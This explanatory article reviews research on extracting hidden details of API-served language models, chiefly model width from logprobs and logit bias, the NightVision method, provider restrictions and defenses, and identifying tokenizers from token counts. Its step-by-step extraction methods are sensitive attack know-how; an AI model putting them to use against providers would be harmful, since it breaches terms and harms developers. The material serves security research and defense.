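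The first reason is weak because two of the four LLaMA widths, 5,120 and 6,656, are not powers of two, and neither is the 1,536 of OpenAI's own babbage-002. *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs* (Erdil, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed 4,608 instead, which lies within the measured range and equals 512 times 9. NVIDIA's A100 chip has 108 processing units, also a multiple of 9, so matrices of this width would divide efficiently among them. Erdil gave this width about even odds.

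The argument from errors is stronger than it may look, because even rare mistakes could have corrupted 504 outputs, about 8% of the sample. Each output was assembled from many queries. If an output covered 6,000 tokens at three per query, it took 2,000 queries, so mistaking one version of the output for another once in every 20,000 or so queries could have corrupted that many outputs.

A larger sample could settle the question. If corrupted outputs caused the excess, doubling the sample to 12,000 would double the number of corrupted outputs and move the drop to about 5,100. If the width is 4,608, the drop would not move.

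Researchers have measured only an upper bound of about 4,650 on the model's width, so 4,096 is still a guess. The widths that OpenAI confirmed for Carlini and colleagues are for different versions of the model, so publishing them would not necessarily settle the question.

### From width to parameter count

Finlayson and colleagues thought gpt-3.5-turbo likely had about 7 billion active parameters, because most known transformers with its estimated width of 4,096 have about that many parameters. A very different number would make the model unusually narrow or wide for its size, and such models often perform worse.

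The pattern also holds for three newer dense models that Ellis and colleagues tested, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and OLMo-3-7B. But it depends on developers choosing similar numbers of layers. Erdil estimates a dense model's parameter count as 10 times the number of layers times the square of the width. For Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the formula gives 5.4 billion, which is somewhat low.

Ellis and colleagues use a more detailed formula for models built like LLaMA. With the proportions of Llama 3 8B, and leaving out a negligible term, it becomes

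parameters ≈ 2lh + 13Dh²

where l is the vocabulary size, h the width and D the number of layers. The first term covers the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits. Of the 13h² weights in each layer, 2.5h² belong to attention, which mixes in information from other tokens, and 10.5h² to the *feed-forward block*, which then processes each token's vector separately.

At a width of 4,096, each layer adds about 218 million parameters, so a model with 64 layers would be nearly twice as large as one with 32. Increasing the width to 4,608 would make each layer only 27% larger.

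A mixture of experts weakens the link further. Its experts are typically separate feed-forward blocks within each layer. Every expert returns a vector of the same length h, and the model adds these vectors, so the final matrix has the same shape whether each layer has one expert or a hundred. The table applies the formula to five designs with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000. Each expert is as large as the dense model's feed-forward block.

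| Layers | Experts per layer | Experts used per token | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 (dense) | 1 | 3.8 billion | 3.8 billion |
| 32 | 1 (dense) | 1 | 7.2 billion | 7.2 billion |
| 64 | 1 (dense) | 1 | 14.2 billion | 14.2 billion |
| 32 | 8 | 2 | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion |
| 32 | 64 | 2 | 362 billion | 12.9 billion |

An outsider who measured the width of any of these designs would get 4,096. The design with eight experts is that of Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model that the French company Mistral released in December 2023, shortly before either group published.

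Finlayson and colleagues acknowledged that gpt-3.5-turbo's total parameter count could be much higher than 7 billion if it was a mixture of experts. Erdil thought the total was probably three or four times as high, but had no measurement of the number of experts. Even the number of parameters active for each token is uncertain. In Mixtral, for example, each token passes through two full-size experts, so it uses nearly twice as many weights as it would in a dense model of the same width and depth.

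## How did developers restrict their APIs, and what did that cost users?

The 2024 extractions depended on logprobs and logit bias, which a developer can remove from an API without changing the model. Carlini and colleagues described their attack to every service they knew to be vulnerable before publishing it, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. Both companies have since removed other settings, probably for reasons mostly unrelated to hiding a model's width.

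### Restrictions from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI had already, in 2023, stopped customers from combining two API options, *echo* and logprobs, though each still worked alone. The *echo* option returned the customer's prompt along with the answer, and a customer who used both options also got logprobs for the prompt's tokens. One query with a 1,000-token prompt could therefore reveal the model's top predictions at about 1,000 positions. The change removed the cheapest way to collect many outputs, so Carlini's group later had to make the model repeat a token.

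The restriction also prevented customers from getting the probability a model assigned to text they supplied. Multiple-choice tests like those Gao ran in 2021 use these probabilities to compare several fixed answers.

Carlini and colleagues describe the changes of early 2024 only in general terms as defenses that prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on the expense to deter attackers, since the slow search that needs no logprobs was still possible.

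The next restrictions came with *reasoning models*, which write a long intermediate text, mostly hidden from the customer, before they answer. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, lists temperature, logprobs and logit bias among the settings these models do not support. OpenAI did not apply these restrictions uniformly. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* on its developer forum, one user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" for the original GPT-5 models, but several users got logprobs from GPT-5.1 and later versions.

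Google and OpenAI restricted their newest models further in 2026. According to Tech Dev Notes (2026), which tracks changes to developer documentation, Google deprecated temperature on July 21, along with top-p and top-k, two related settings that limit the random draw to the most likely tokens. According to Google's migration guide, the API ignores all three settings starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and will return an error for them in future generations. On September 3, OpenAI announced in its *Changelog* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra would not accept custom temperature or top-p values and would not return logprobs.

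Some of OpenAI's cheaper models still allow customers to use temperature and logprobs. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove both from their requests unless they turn reasoning off. They can do that with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

### What the APIs expose in late 2026

The table combines that guide with the company's general reference, OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, and Google's documentation.

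| Feature | OpenAI GPT-6 models, reasoning on | OpenAI GPT-6 models, reasoning off | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprobs | None | Up to 20 per position | Up to 20 in an older guide |
| Logit bias | In the general reference; support varies by model | In the general reference; support varies by model | Not among the listed settings |
| Temperature | Fixed | 0 to 2 | Ignored from Gemini 3.6 Flash on |
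| Seed | Deprecated | Deprecated | Best effort |
| Token counts | Prompt, answer, cached and reasoning tokens | Same | Now include response schemas and function-calling data |

It is unclear whether Google still offers logprobs. An older version of Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* described an option to return the logprobs of 1 to 20 top candidates. The current version omits this option, but Google Cloud's technical reference still includes the fields for requesting them.

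Anthropic's API offered neither logprobs nor a logit bias in 2025, so the 2024 methods never applied to its models. xAI's API did return logprobs that year.

Customers send a *seed* to request the same random draws again, so that they can reproduce an answer. OpenAI paired it with a *system fingerprint*, a code identifying its server configuration, so that customers could see when a change on OpenAI's side might have affected their results. OpenAI has deprecated both. But it reports detailed token counts, which separate the hidden reasoning tokens from the rest of the answer.

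OpenAI poorly fits the usual pattern that Ellis and colleagues described, in which an API returns one logprob per token and doesn't allow logit bias. OpenAI's models can return four times as many logprobs with reasoning off as the API did at the start of 2024, while GPT-6 Astra returns none.

The general reference still describes a logit bias of −100 to 100. The cheapest 2024 method would work with it only if the server adds the bias before calculating the logprobs it returns, and the reference does not specify the order.

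### Stated reasons and likely ones

Carlini and colleagues state that OpenAI and Google made the early 2024 changes in response to their attack. The reasons for the later restrictions are less certain. Ellis and colleagues attribute the limits on logprobs and logit bias to the 2024 results, but they hedge more in their abstract ("perhaps in response") than in the body of the paper.

OpenAI gives no reason for its restrictions in its GPT-6 guide or changelog. Google does give one for temperature, warning in its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* that values below 1.0 may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning.

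Hiding the width probably wasn't OpenAI's main reason for removing logprobs from reasoning models. The widths of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are as secret as that of GPT-6 Astra, yet both models still return logprobs with reasoning off. A better explanation is that logprobs mean less to customers when a model reasons, because the probability of each word in the answer then depends on hidden reasoning that differs from run to run.

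Developers may also want to prevent *distillation*, the training of one model to imitate another. Probabilities give an imitator more to train on than the text alone because they also show how the model ranked the alternatives. Finlayson and colleagues mention this as a possible reason that APIs don't return full outputs, along with the expense of sending 100,000 numbers per token.

Some apparent restrictions may be bugs. In the forum thread, one user found that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned one logprob per token but failed with a generic server error when asked for two or more. Another user later got 20 logprobs per token from GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed. A deliberate ban would normally produce a clear refusal, as it did on the original GPT-5 models. An outsider who tests an API only once could mistake a bug for a deliberate restriction.

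### What users lost

Customers used logit bias to keep a model's output in a required format, block unwanted words, and imitate *fine-tuning* (further training on a specific task) without access to the weights. Logprobs gave them a rough measure of the model's confidence in each word.

Temperature has more users than either. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Was temperature and topP removal intentional?*, one customer argues that long conversations need a lower temperature and top-p, and that Gemini 3.5 Flash is unsuitable for them without those settings. Google recommends that customers who want more predictable answers use written instructions, which can influence what a model writes but do not make it choose the most likely token every time.

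With the same two models, Google also stopped letting customers write the first words of the model's answer. Programmers had used this to suppress introductory remarks or force an answer into a data format. Google suggests a system instruction or its structured-output feature instead.

### Defenses and their weaknesses

Removing logit bias would have stopped both 2024 attacks, and Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it. Carlini and colleagues were less sure that this would last, because other settings, such as temperature, can also leak logits. If two tokens' logits differ by 9, the more likely one appears about 8,100 times as often as the other at a temperature of 1, but only about 90 times as often at 2. Someone who draws enough answers at a high temperature can therefore estimate the gap by counting how often each token appears.

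A milder option is to replace logit bias with a *block-list* of tokens that the model must not write. Carlini and colleagues expected this to preserve some uses and still prevent their attack. But a block-list leaks as well if the API also returns logprobs that it calculates after applying the ban. Banning a token of probability p divides every other token's probability by 1 − p, so

p = 1 − exp(y − y′)

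where y and y′ are the top token's logprob before and after the ban. In the example with "mat", "sofa" and "moon", banning "moon" raises "mat" from 67% to 73%, and the formula gives 9% for "moon". Rounding makes this imprecise for rare tokens, as it did with the bias of −1. A provider can avoid the leak by reporting the probabilities from before the ban.

The provider could instead forbid customers to use logit bias and logprobs in the same query, much as OpenAI did with echo and logprobs. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this would only make the attack about ten times more expensive. Finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 would then have cost roughly $8,000 instead of $800, still a trivial sum for a competitor.

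Finlayson and colleagues add that the expensive step, collecting a model's output subspace, needs to be done only once. After someone publishes the subspace, anyone can reconstruct a new full output from about as many logits as the model's width. For a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, that is about 24 times fewer logits than the full output contains.

*Rate limits* can hide a model's width because an outsider needs more logits per prompt than that width to infer it. At five logits per query, a cap of 800 logit-bias queries per prompt would limit each prompt to 4,000 logits and hide the width of any model wider than that. The provider would have to use the same cap for all its models, because a cap tailored to each model would reveal that model's width. It would also have to store and pool every customer's queries, or an attacker could divide the work among many accounts.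 Carlini and colleagues warn that such a pool creates privacy risks.

Instead of setting a fixed cap, a provider can try to detect suspicious queries. Thousands of requests that differ only in their logit biases should stand out, but an attacker can vary the prompts and spread the requests over time. Researchers have proposed detectors for earlier kinds of model stealing, and others have often found ways around them.

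*Noise* can hide the width because random errors in the logits add independent directions to the outputs, so the singular values no longer drop sharply. Enough noise would prevent the attack, but it would also make the logprobs less accurate for everyone. If the server draws new noise for every request, an attacker can average out the noise by repeating the request, and a hundred repetitions reduce it to a tenth. Averaging wouldn't remove noise that depends only on the prompt, but then honest customers couldn't remove it that way either.

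The remaining defenses change the model. Carlini and colleagues suggest splitting the final layer in two, with a nonlinear function in between and an intermediate vector longer than the vocabulary. The outputs would then no longer lie in a subspace whose dimension is as small as the model's width. But for a vocabulary of 100,000, the last matrix alone would have more than 10 billion weights, compared with 410 million for an ordinary final layer of width 4,096.

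As a defense, Finlayson and colleagues point to models that read and write single bytes instead of tokens. A byte has only 256 possible values, fewer than the width of any large model, so counting the dimensions of the outputs doesn't reveal the width. They consider this the most expensive defense because the developer would have to train a new model.

Developers can more easily make an existing model look wider than it is. They add extra columns to the final matrix W, at right angles to the real ones, and append random numbers to the hidden vector before each multiplication. The extra columns are too small to affect predictions noticeably but large enough to look like real dimensions. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024. This added about 13 million weights, a tenth of the model's size.

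This defense has the same weakness as noise. If the random numbers change with every request, averaging the outputs of a repeated prompt would shrink the fake dimensions but not the real ones. Because padding can only add dimensions, the measured width would still be an upper bound on the real width.

Developers also rely on contracts. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 forbade API customers to "engage in model extraction or stealing attacks". This clause can deter companies that have something to lose, but it also covers researchers who want to check what the provider is serving. Carlini's group avoided the problem by getting OpenAI's permission first.

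### Flaw or feature?

Carlini and colleagues treated the leak as a security vulnerability and waited to publish until the affected services had defenses in place. They argued that publication was safe in the long run because attackers would probably find the same weakness on their own, as Finlayson's group had. Finlayson and colleagues preferred to call the leak a feature that providers might keep so customers can check what they are paying for.

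The two groups disagree less about immediate harm than these labels suggest. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of someone learning the final layer. Finlayson and colleagues add that a competitor cannot use the width to recover that layer exactly or to improve its own model. The groups differ mainly in their priorities, as Carlini's worried that later attacks might recover more of the model, while Finlayson's worried about what customers would lose if providers closed the leak.

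Finlayson's case rests on the fact that a model's outputs and its output subspace can change separately. The group interprets the combinations as follows.

| What the customer observes | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Same logits, same subspace | No update |
| Different logits, same subspace | A new hidden prompt, or fine-tuning of only part of the model |
| Subspace changed by a low-rank amount | A LoRA update |
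| Subspace changed altogether | Fine-tuning of the whole model |

The method in the second row works because the subspace depends only on W. Changing the hidden prompt or retraining the earlier layers alters the hidden vectors that W multiplies, but not W.

*LoRA* fine-tunes a model with little compute by adding the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. In the final layer, it changes W to W + AB, where A has r columns, B has r rows, and r is small. Finlayson and colleagues left finding an efficient test for such updates to future work, but the geometry suggests one. The output subspaces before and after the update share at least h − r dimensions, where h is the model's width. For a width of 4,096 and an r of 16, outputs from before and after the update would together span at most 4,112 dimensions, while outputs from two unrelated models would span 8,192. The test would miss LoRA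 updates to other layers, which do not change the subspace and belong in the second row.

The last row is ambiguous because the subspace also changes when a provider switches to a different model. A customer would know that something important had changed, but not what it was.

Customers could also use the subspace to detect a provider that sells someone else's open-weight model as its own, perhaps in breach of a noncommercial license. They would compute the subspace from the public weights and compare it with the API's outputs. A match is strong evidence of copying, and the provider can't prevent one by adding a hidden prompt. Fine-tuning the model slightly can prevent a match, though, so a mismatch doesn't rule out copying.

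Measuring a subspace takes too many queries to be a practical daily check. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2025) introduced a much cheaper test that requests a single token of output. Because logprobs usually vary a little between identical requests, the test averages each token's logprob over repeated requests and compares the averages from different times. It detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning and cost about a thousandth as much as earlier methods. The test shows that something changed but not which row of the table applies, so a customer could run it regularly and investigate only when it detects a change.

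Neither method proves where an output came from. Anyone who knows a model's subspace can combine old outputs into new ones that also lie in it, and pass off these invented logprobs as the model's own. The 2025 paper by Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta on forgery-resistant signatures instead uses the ellipse on which a model's outputs lie as its signature. A random combination of outputs almost never lies on this ellipse, and an impostor could not practically recover it for a large model.

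They propose that the developer share the ellipse, like a secret key, with a trusted verifier, who could then check whether a set of logprobs came from the model without seeing the prompt or the full weights. The verifier must keep the ellipse secret because anyone who has it can forge outputs. The scheme would protect against impostors, but it requires the developer's cooperation. Customers can use the subspace and logprob tests to check a developer that doesn't want to cooperate.

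All these checks require logprobs, so customers of GPT-6 Astra cannot run them. They have also lost OpenAI's own signal of changes on its servers, because OpenAI has deprecated the system fingerprint.

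## Can width still be measured when an API shows one probability per token?

Both 2024 attacks used logit bias to choose which tokens' probabilities the API would return. If an API has no logit bias and returns only the logprob of the token the model produced, an outsider gets one probability per request, for a token picked at random. In July 2026 Ellis and colleagues showed that their method, NightVision, can still estimate a model's width from a very large number of such requests. Its second phase estimates depth and parameter count from this width and the model's response times.

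### Filling a table by chance

As in 2024, the outsider wants a table with a row for each prompt, a column for each token and a logprob in every cell. Each request now fills at most one cell. The API reports the token's logprob directly, so one draw of a token is enough. But a model usually gives most of its probability to a few tokens, so ordinary prompts would leave most of the table empty. NightVision deals with this as follows:

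1. Search for prompts that leave the model very uncertain about the next token. The program tries strings of five random characters, drawn from Latin, Arabic, Braille, emoji and other groups. It then changes the most promising string one character at a time, and finally keeps the 20,000 strings whose most likely next token has the lowest probability.
2. Send each prompt up to a million times at a temperature of 2, recording each token and its logprob.
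3. Delete the row or column with the largest share of empty cells, and repeat until the table has no gaps. The remaining columns are the *common set*, the tokens that appeared under every remaining prompt.
4. Compute the spectrum of this table, meaning its sorted singular values or their squares, and find where it bends.
5. Round the position of the bend up to a multiple of 128.

The prompts matter more than the temperature. For one high-uncertainty prompt, raising the temperature cut the 100 most likely tokens' share of the probability from 68% to 14%. For a prompt with a more predictable continuation, it cut the top 100's share from 95% to 34%. The temperature does not distort the width, because dividing all the logits by the same number leaves the rank unchanged.

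The common set must be larger than the width because a table's rank cannot exceed its number of columns. With 3,000 common tokens, a model of width 4,096 and one of width 8,192 would both produce a table of rank 3,000. The rank cannot exceed the number of rows either, so the number of prompts left after the deletions must also be larger than the width.

### How many draws the common set needs

Ellis and colleagues proved how many draws are enough in an idealized case where every token is equally likely. With n prompts, k draws per prompt and a vocabulary of l tokens, the expected size of the common set is

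l × (1 − (1 − 1/l)^k)^n

The inner bracket is the chance that a given token appears at least once under one prompt, and the power n requires it to appear under all of them. The theorem states that the common set has at least h tokens, with probability 1 − δ, if the expected size is at least

h + √(2h ln(1/δ)) + 2 ln(1/δ)

For a width of 4,096 and a 95% chance of success, the expected size must be about 4,259. The table shows how many draws this requires in a typical case and three variations.

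| Vocabulary | Width | Prompts | Draws per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4,096 | 20,000 | 875,000 |
| 100,000 | 8,192 | 20,000 | 900,000 |
| 100,000 | 4,096 | 5,000 | 737,000 |
| 200,000 | 4,096 | 20,000 | 1,711,000 |

Doubling the width increases the number of draws by only 3%, while doubling the vocabulary nearly doubles it. Using a quarter of the prompts somewhat reduces the draws per prompt and cuts the total from 17.5 billion to 3.7 billion, but then nearly all the prompts have to remain after the deletions.

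In real models, some tokens are more likely than others, so a more general version of the theorem replaces 1/l with the lowest probability of any token the outsider needs. If that probability is a tenth of 1/l, each prompt needs about ten times as many draws. Wide models are therefore harder to measure than the table suggests, because a larger common set has to include rarer tokens. Deleting the worst prompts helps, because a token then has to appear only under the remaining prompts. In a test on the smallest SmolLM model, which has 135 million parameters, these deletions kept the number of draws below the theorem's bound.

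### Finding the bend

In the 2024 attacks, the singular values dropped sharply at the model's width. NightVision's singular values decline gradually, and those that reflect the model merge into those that reflect rounding errors. Ellis and colleagues ran their models in *bfloat16*, a 16-bit number format with two to three decimal digits of precision, which rounds logits between 8 and 16 to the nearest multiple of 0.0625.

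*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) measured the effect of such errors on a toy model with a width of 64. With random errors of about 0.0001 in each logit, the 64th singular value was nearly 25,000 times the 65th. With errors of about 1, it was only 2.6 times as large, but this was still the largest ratio between consecutive singular values, so it still indicated the correct width.

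Some commercial models have the same coarse rounding. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues inferred the number format by searching for a constant that turns the logprobs back into values the format can represent. They found bfloat16 logits in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and more precise 32-bit logits in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0.

To find a bend when there is no sharp drop, NightVision takes the arctangent of each squared singular value. This squeezes the large values toward a plateau at about 1.57 and barely changes the small ones. It then uses two points in the curve's slope to bracket the end of the plateau, and picks the sharpest downward turn between them. For OLMo-3-7B, whose width is 4,096, the bracket ran from 3,585 to 4,730, and the sharpest turn was within a few places of the true width.

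The last step rounds the estimate up to a multiple of 128, because most developers choose such widths. This can correct a slight underestimate. For example, it would turn the 757 that Carlini and colleagues measured for GPT-2 Small into the correct 768. But it can also make a slight overestimate much worse. If the true width were 4,096, an estimate of 4,097 would become 4,224. One of the test models, SmolLM2-135M, has a width of 576, halfway between two multiples of 128, so its rounded estimate is always at least 11% off.

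### Accuracy on open-weight models

Ellis and colleagues chose the method's settings using seven models and tested it on 32 others. The average error in width was 23%. The estimate was exactly right for 4 models and within 10% for 12. In the hardest cases, dense models from the Llama, Granite and Qwen families, the estimate was off by 49% to 64%.

The overall average understates the error to expect on commercial models, because it includes small models, which are easier to measure. On test models with about 4 billion parameters or more, the average error was around 40%. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, since 12 of the 32 models are versions of IBM's Granite and several of those have identical dimensions.

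On mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, the average error was only 9%. Ellis and colleagues suggest that this is because each token passes through fewer parameters, so the spectrum takes shape sooner. A simpler explanation is that none of the six MoE models tested was wider than 2,048, while many of the dense models had a width of 4,096. A test on wide MoE models would show which explanation is right. Until then, the 9% is weak evidence about large commercial MoE models.

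The method underestimated the width of Llama-3.1-8B because it had too few samples. The true width is 4,096, but even at a million draws per prompt the bracket ran only from 1,655 to 3,077. The spectrum had not yet filled out to the true width, so the program found a bend too early. By the theorem, a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens requires about 1.1 million draws per prompt even if all tokens are equally likely. The method worked on OLMo-3-7B, which has the same width but a vocabulary of 100,352, requiring about 880,000 draws. Vocabulary size can't be the whole explanation, because the Granite models have vocabularies no larger than OLMo's and some were still among the worst cases. Their outputs may have been less evenly spread.

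An outsider studying a closed model would not know the true width and could easily mistake such a result for it. One check is to collect more samples and see whether the estimate rises. If it does, the earlier figure was only a lower bound.

### What it costs

NightVision typically needs between 100 billion and 1 trillion tokens per model, with a median of about 400 billion. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, the median would cost $400,000. Each request uses about 40 tokens, so the median is about 10 billion requests, which would take almost four months at 1,000 per second. About 31 of the 40 tokens are the system prompt, which Ellis and colleagues counted in full for each request. If the provider did not charge for it, the bill would fall by about three-quarters.

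In the 23 cases where NightVision came within 30% of the true width, it used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the version of the 2024 attack that uses a logit bias and one logprob. The median was about 50 times as many.

This comparison favors NightVision because it assumes the older attack measures every token in the vocabulary, when measuring slightly more tokens than the width is enough. For OLMo-3-7B, at the same price, the older attack would cost about $13,600 if it covered the full vocabulary and under $1,000 if it covered 5,000 tokens. NightVision cost about 33 times the first figure and more than 600 times the second. The older attack also normally finds the width to within one or two dimensions, compared with 30% for NightVision.

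Ellis and colleagues expect that more efficient prompts or attacks exist, but none seems to have appeared for the same kind of API as of early December 2026.

### Untested on commercial models

Ellis and colleagues did not measure any commercial model. They ran their test models on their own hardware, and the models had at most 30 billion parameters. The widths were at most 4,096, half the width of LLaMA 65B, which was released in 2023.

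A commercial API could add errors that these tests did not include. In 2024 gpt-3.5-turbo returned several versions of the same output, and an outsider who sees only one logprob per request can't use Finlayson and colleagues' method to tell them apart. A row assembled from a million requests could therefore mix versions, which would raise the width estimate.

*What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that Gemini and several OpenAI models expose the top 20 logprobs per request. These extra logprobs would be of limited help because, without a logit bias, repeating a prompt returns the same 20 tokens each time, and the common set needs thousands. The method also requires a high temperature, which some of the newest models no longer allow.

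Providers that want to keep returning logprobs could hide the bend with noise. In *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) generate the noise from the model's last hidden vector and a secret key. The same prompt always gets the same noise, so averaging cannot remove it. Their preferred version first reshapes the logits without changing their order, then adds Gaussian noise. It withstood every attack they tried, including attacks with access to all the logits. They did not test it against NightVision, which would probably do worse with a blurred spectrum.

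### When the API returns no logprobs

NightVision needs logprobs, but the width can still be measured without them if the API accepts a logit bias. The best search by Carlini and colleagues used no logprobs and took 3.7 queries per logit. Measuring 5,000 tokens under 5,000 prompts would take about 93 million queries, which would cost roughly $3,000 at the same price and 33 tokens per query. Removing logit bias therefore does far more to hide the width than removing logprobs.

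Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, carried out such an extraction using only token choices. They tested it on a model they served themselves, with 260,000 parameters, a vocabulary of 512 and a width of 64. They recovered the exact width from 72 inputs, using about 14,300 token choices per input, or about a million in total. They have not tried it on larger vocabularies.

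They also recovered the constant that separates relative logits from the original ones, which earlier attacks could not do. In exact arithmetic, adding the same number to every logit never changes which token has the highest one. But computers store large numbers less precisely than small ones, and the spacing between the values they can store doubles at each power of two. A carefully chosen bias can push two logits past a power of two, where rounding changes which one is higher, and this reveals how large the logits originally were. A provider can prevent this by subtracting the highest logit from every logit before adding the bias. That would not hide the width, which can be measured from the gaps between logits alone.

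If the API offers neither logprobs nor a logit bias, an outsider can still estimate probabilities by sampling tokens and counting them. Estimating a probability to within about 3% takes around 1,000 appearances of the token. With 100,000 equally likely tokens, this requires 100 million samples per prompt, a hundred times NightVision's maximum. Doing this for 20,000 prompts would cost about $80 million, and nobody has shown that the bend would be visible in such data.

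Rough probabilities might be enough, because even the order of the logits carries some information about the width. For each prompt, Boyle and colleagues arranged random numbers in the same order as Mistral-7B's logits, and they found a signal in the spectrum at the model's true width. Working out the order of thousands of tokens from text alone would still take very many samples.

Other methods that work from text alone estimate parameter count instead of width. For example, *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) derives lower bounds from how well a model has memorized popular texts.

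## How can a hidden tokenizer be identified, and what does it show?

Even APIs that return no probabilities, such as GPT-6 Astra's, usually report how many tokens each prompt and answer contained. Outsiders can often identify a tokenizer from these counts, because two tokenizers rarely produce the same counts across a varied set of texts. Outsiders have also used token-counting services, the chunks in which an answer arrives, and rare tokens that a model mishandles.

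### How a tokenizer splits text

Most developers build their tokenizers with *byte-pair encoding*. This algorithm, as described in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025), starts with a vocabulary of basic symbols, such as single characters. It then repeatedly finds the most frequent pair of neighboring symbols in a body of text and adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token.

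Suppose the text contains "cat" five times and "car" three times. The pair "ca" appears eight times, more than any other pair, so it becomes the first new token. The next two are "cat" and "car". Given a text with "cart" five times, "arm" three times and "car" once, a second program adds "ar", then "car", then "cart".

Each tokenizer splits new text by applying its merges in the order it learned them. The first tokenizer keeps "cat" whole and splits "cart" into "car" and "t", giving token counts of 1 and 2. The second splits "cat" into three letters and keeps "cart" whole, giving counts of 3 and 1. An outsider who saw only these counts could tell the two tokenizers apart.

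Tokenizers differ most on text that is more common in one tokenizer's training data than in another's. For example, a 43-character Arabic sentence in the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* takes 34 tokens with GPT-4's tokenizer and 19 with GPT-5's.

### Comparing reported counts

An API's token count includes everything the model receives, even any hidden system prompt, so an outsider has to compare differences between counts. Suppose one endpoint reports 12, 20 and 31 tokens for three texts and another reports 19, 27 and 38. The second count is always 7 higher, which suggests that both endpoints use the same tokenizer and the second has a longer hidden prompt. If the second endpoint had instead reported 19, 26 and 40, the differences would have been 7, 6 and 9, which a fixed prompt could not explain.

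Users have applied this idea to anonymous models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from many companies. Developers sometimes release a model there under a code name to collect feedback before launch. One such model, Pony Alpha, appeared in February 2026. The blog post *Identifying Pony Alpha* (davedean, 2026) compared the model's token counts for 17 strings with those of four published tokenizers. The table shows five of the strings.

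| String | Pony Alpha | GLM-4 | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number 123456789012345 | 9 | 9 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Control markers specific to GLM | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Qwen's start-of-turn marker plus "system" | 7 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Three animal emoji | 7 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| "The quick brown fox…" | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Pony Alpha's token counts matched those of the tokenizer for GLM-4, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), on 16 of the 17 strings. The other three tokenizers matched on 10 or 11, but six of the strings could not distinguish between the tokenizers because all four produced the same count.

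Control markers are much more useful. A tokenizer that has a marker in its vocabulary counts it as one token, while any other splits it into ordinary pieces. Long numbers also help, because different developers' tokenizers group digits differently. The emoji string was the only mismatch with GLM-4, and davedean took it as a sign that Zhipu had slightly updated its tokenizer for a new model, probably GLM-5.

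### Rebuilding an unpublished tokenizer

This comparison needs a published tokenizer. Anthropic had not released one for Claude 3, so *The Worst (But Only) Claude 3 Tokenizer* (Rando and Tramèr, 2024) reconstructed its behavior from *streaming*, in which an API sends an answer piece by piece as the model writes it.

Researchers asked Claude to repeat a string and recorded the pieces in which the API returned it. The string "asdfasdfasdf" came in several pieces, so the pieces were not just whole words. To check that each piece was one token, they limited the answer to one token and got "as", then to two tokens and got "asdf". The API's reported token count was also always three more than the number of pieces, perhaps because it included markers for the start and end of the text.

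Rando and Tramèr thought their result was very likely a close approximation, but they called it probably the least efficient tokenizer ever built, since the user has to pay for Claude to write out every text. The method depends on the model copying the text exactly and on the provider sending one token at a time.

Anthropic now has an endpoint that returns a text's token count. The program *ctok* uses measurements from it to reproduce Claude's counts offline. Its vocabulary files list pieces of text that each count as exactly one token. To count the tokens in a text, the program finds the smallest number of these pieces that can cover it. The files contain 48,813 pieces for the models from Claude 3 to Opus 4.6, and 15,283 for the tokenizer that Anthropic introduced with Opus 4.7.

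The reconstruction gave the exact token count for both tokenizers on every sample in 22 programming languages and on 250 further code documents, none of which had been used to select the pieces. However, the endpoint does not show where one token ends and the next begins, so if a text can be split in two ways with the same number of pieces, the counts are not enough to tell which split Claude uses.

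An independent measurement in notes on kb.iter.ca (2026) supports part of this. The endpoint counted 80,011 tokens for a string of 80,000 x's under the new tokenizer, while the old one had grouped the x's in fours. The extra 11 tokens equal the fixed overhead that *ctok* adds to each message for Opus 4.7.

The *ctok* figures also show why an outsider needs more than one text to identify a tokenizer. The count for "hello, world" is 10 tokens on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, but Opus 4.6 uses three tokens for the text and seven for overhead, while Opus 4.8 uses four and six. Opus 4.7 has the same vocabulary as Opus 4.8, but its count is 15 because its overhead is five tokens higher. That difference is constant on ordinary text.

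### Tokens that a model mishandles

Some tokens enter the vocabulary because they were common in the tokenizer's training text, but they hardly appear in the model's training text. The model never properly learns what these *glitch tokens* stand for. Willison's *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* explains that the simplest way to find them is to ask the model to repeat a string. The DeepSeek models responded to one token, " Nameeee" with a leading space, as if it were an emoji or a mathematical expression.

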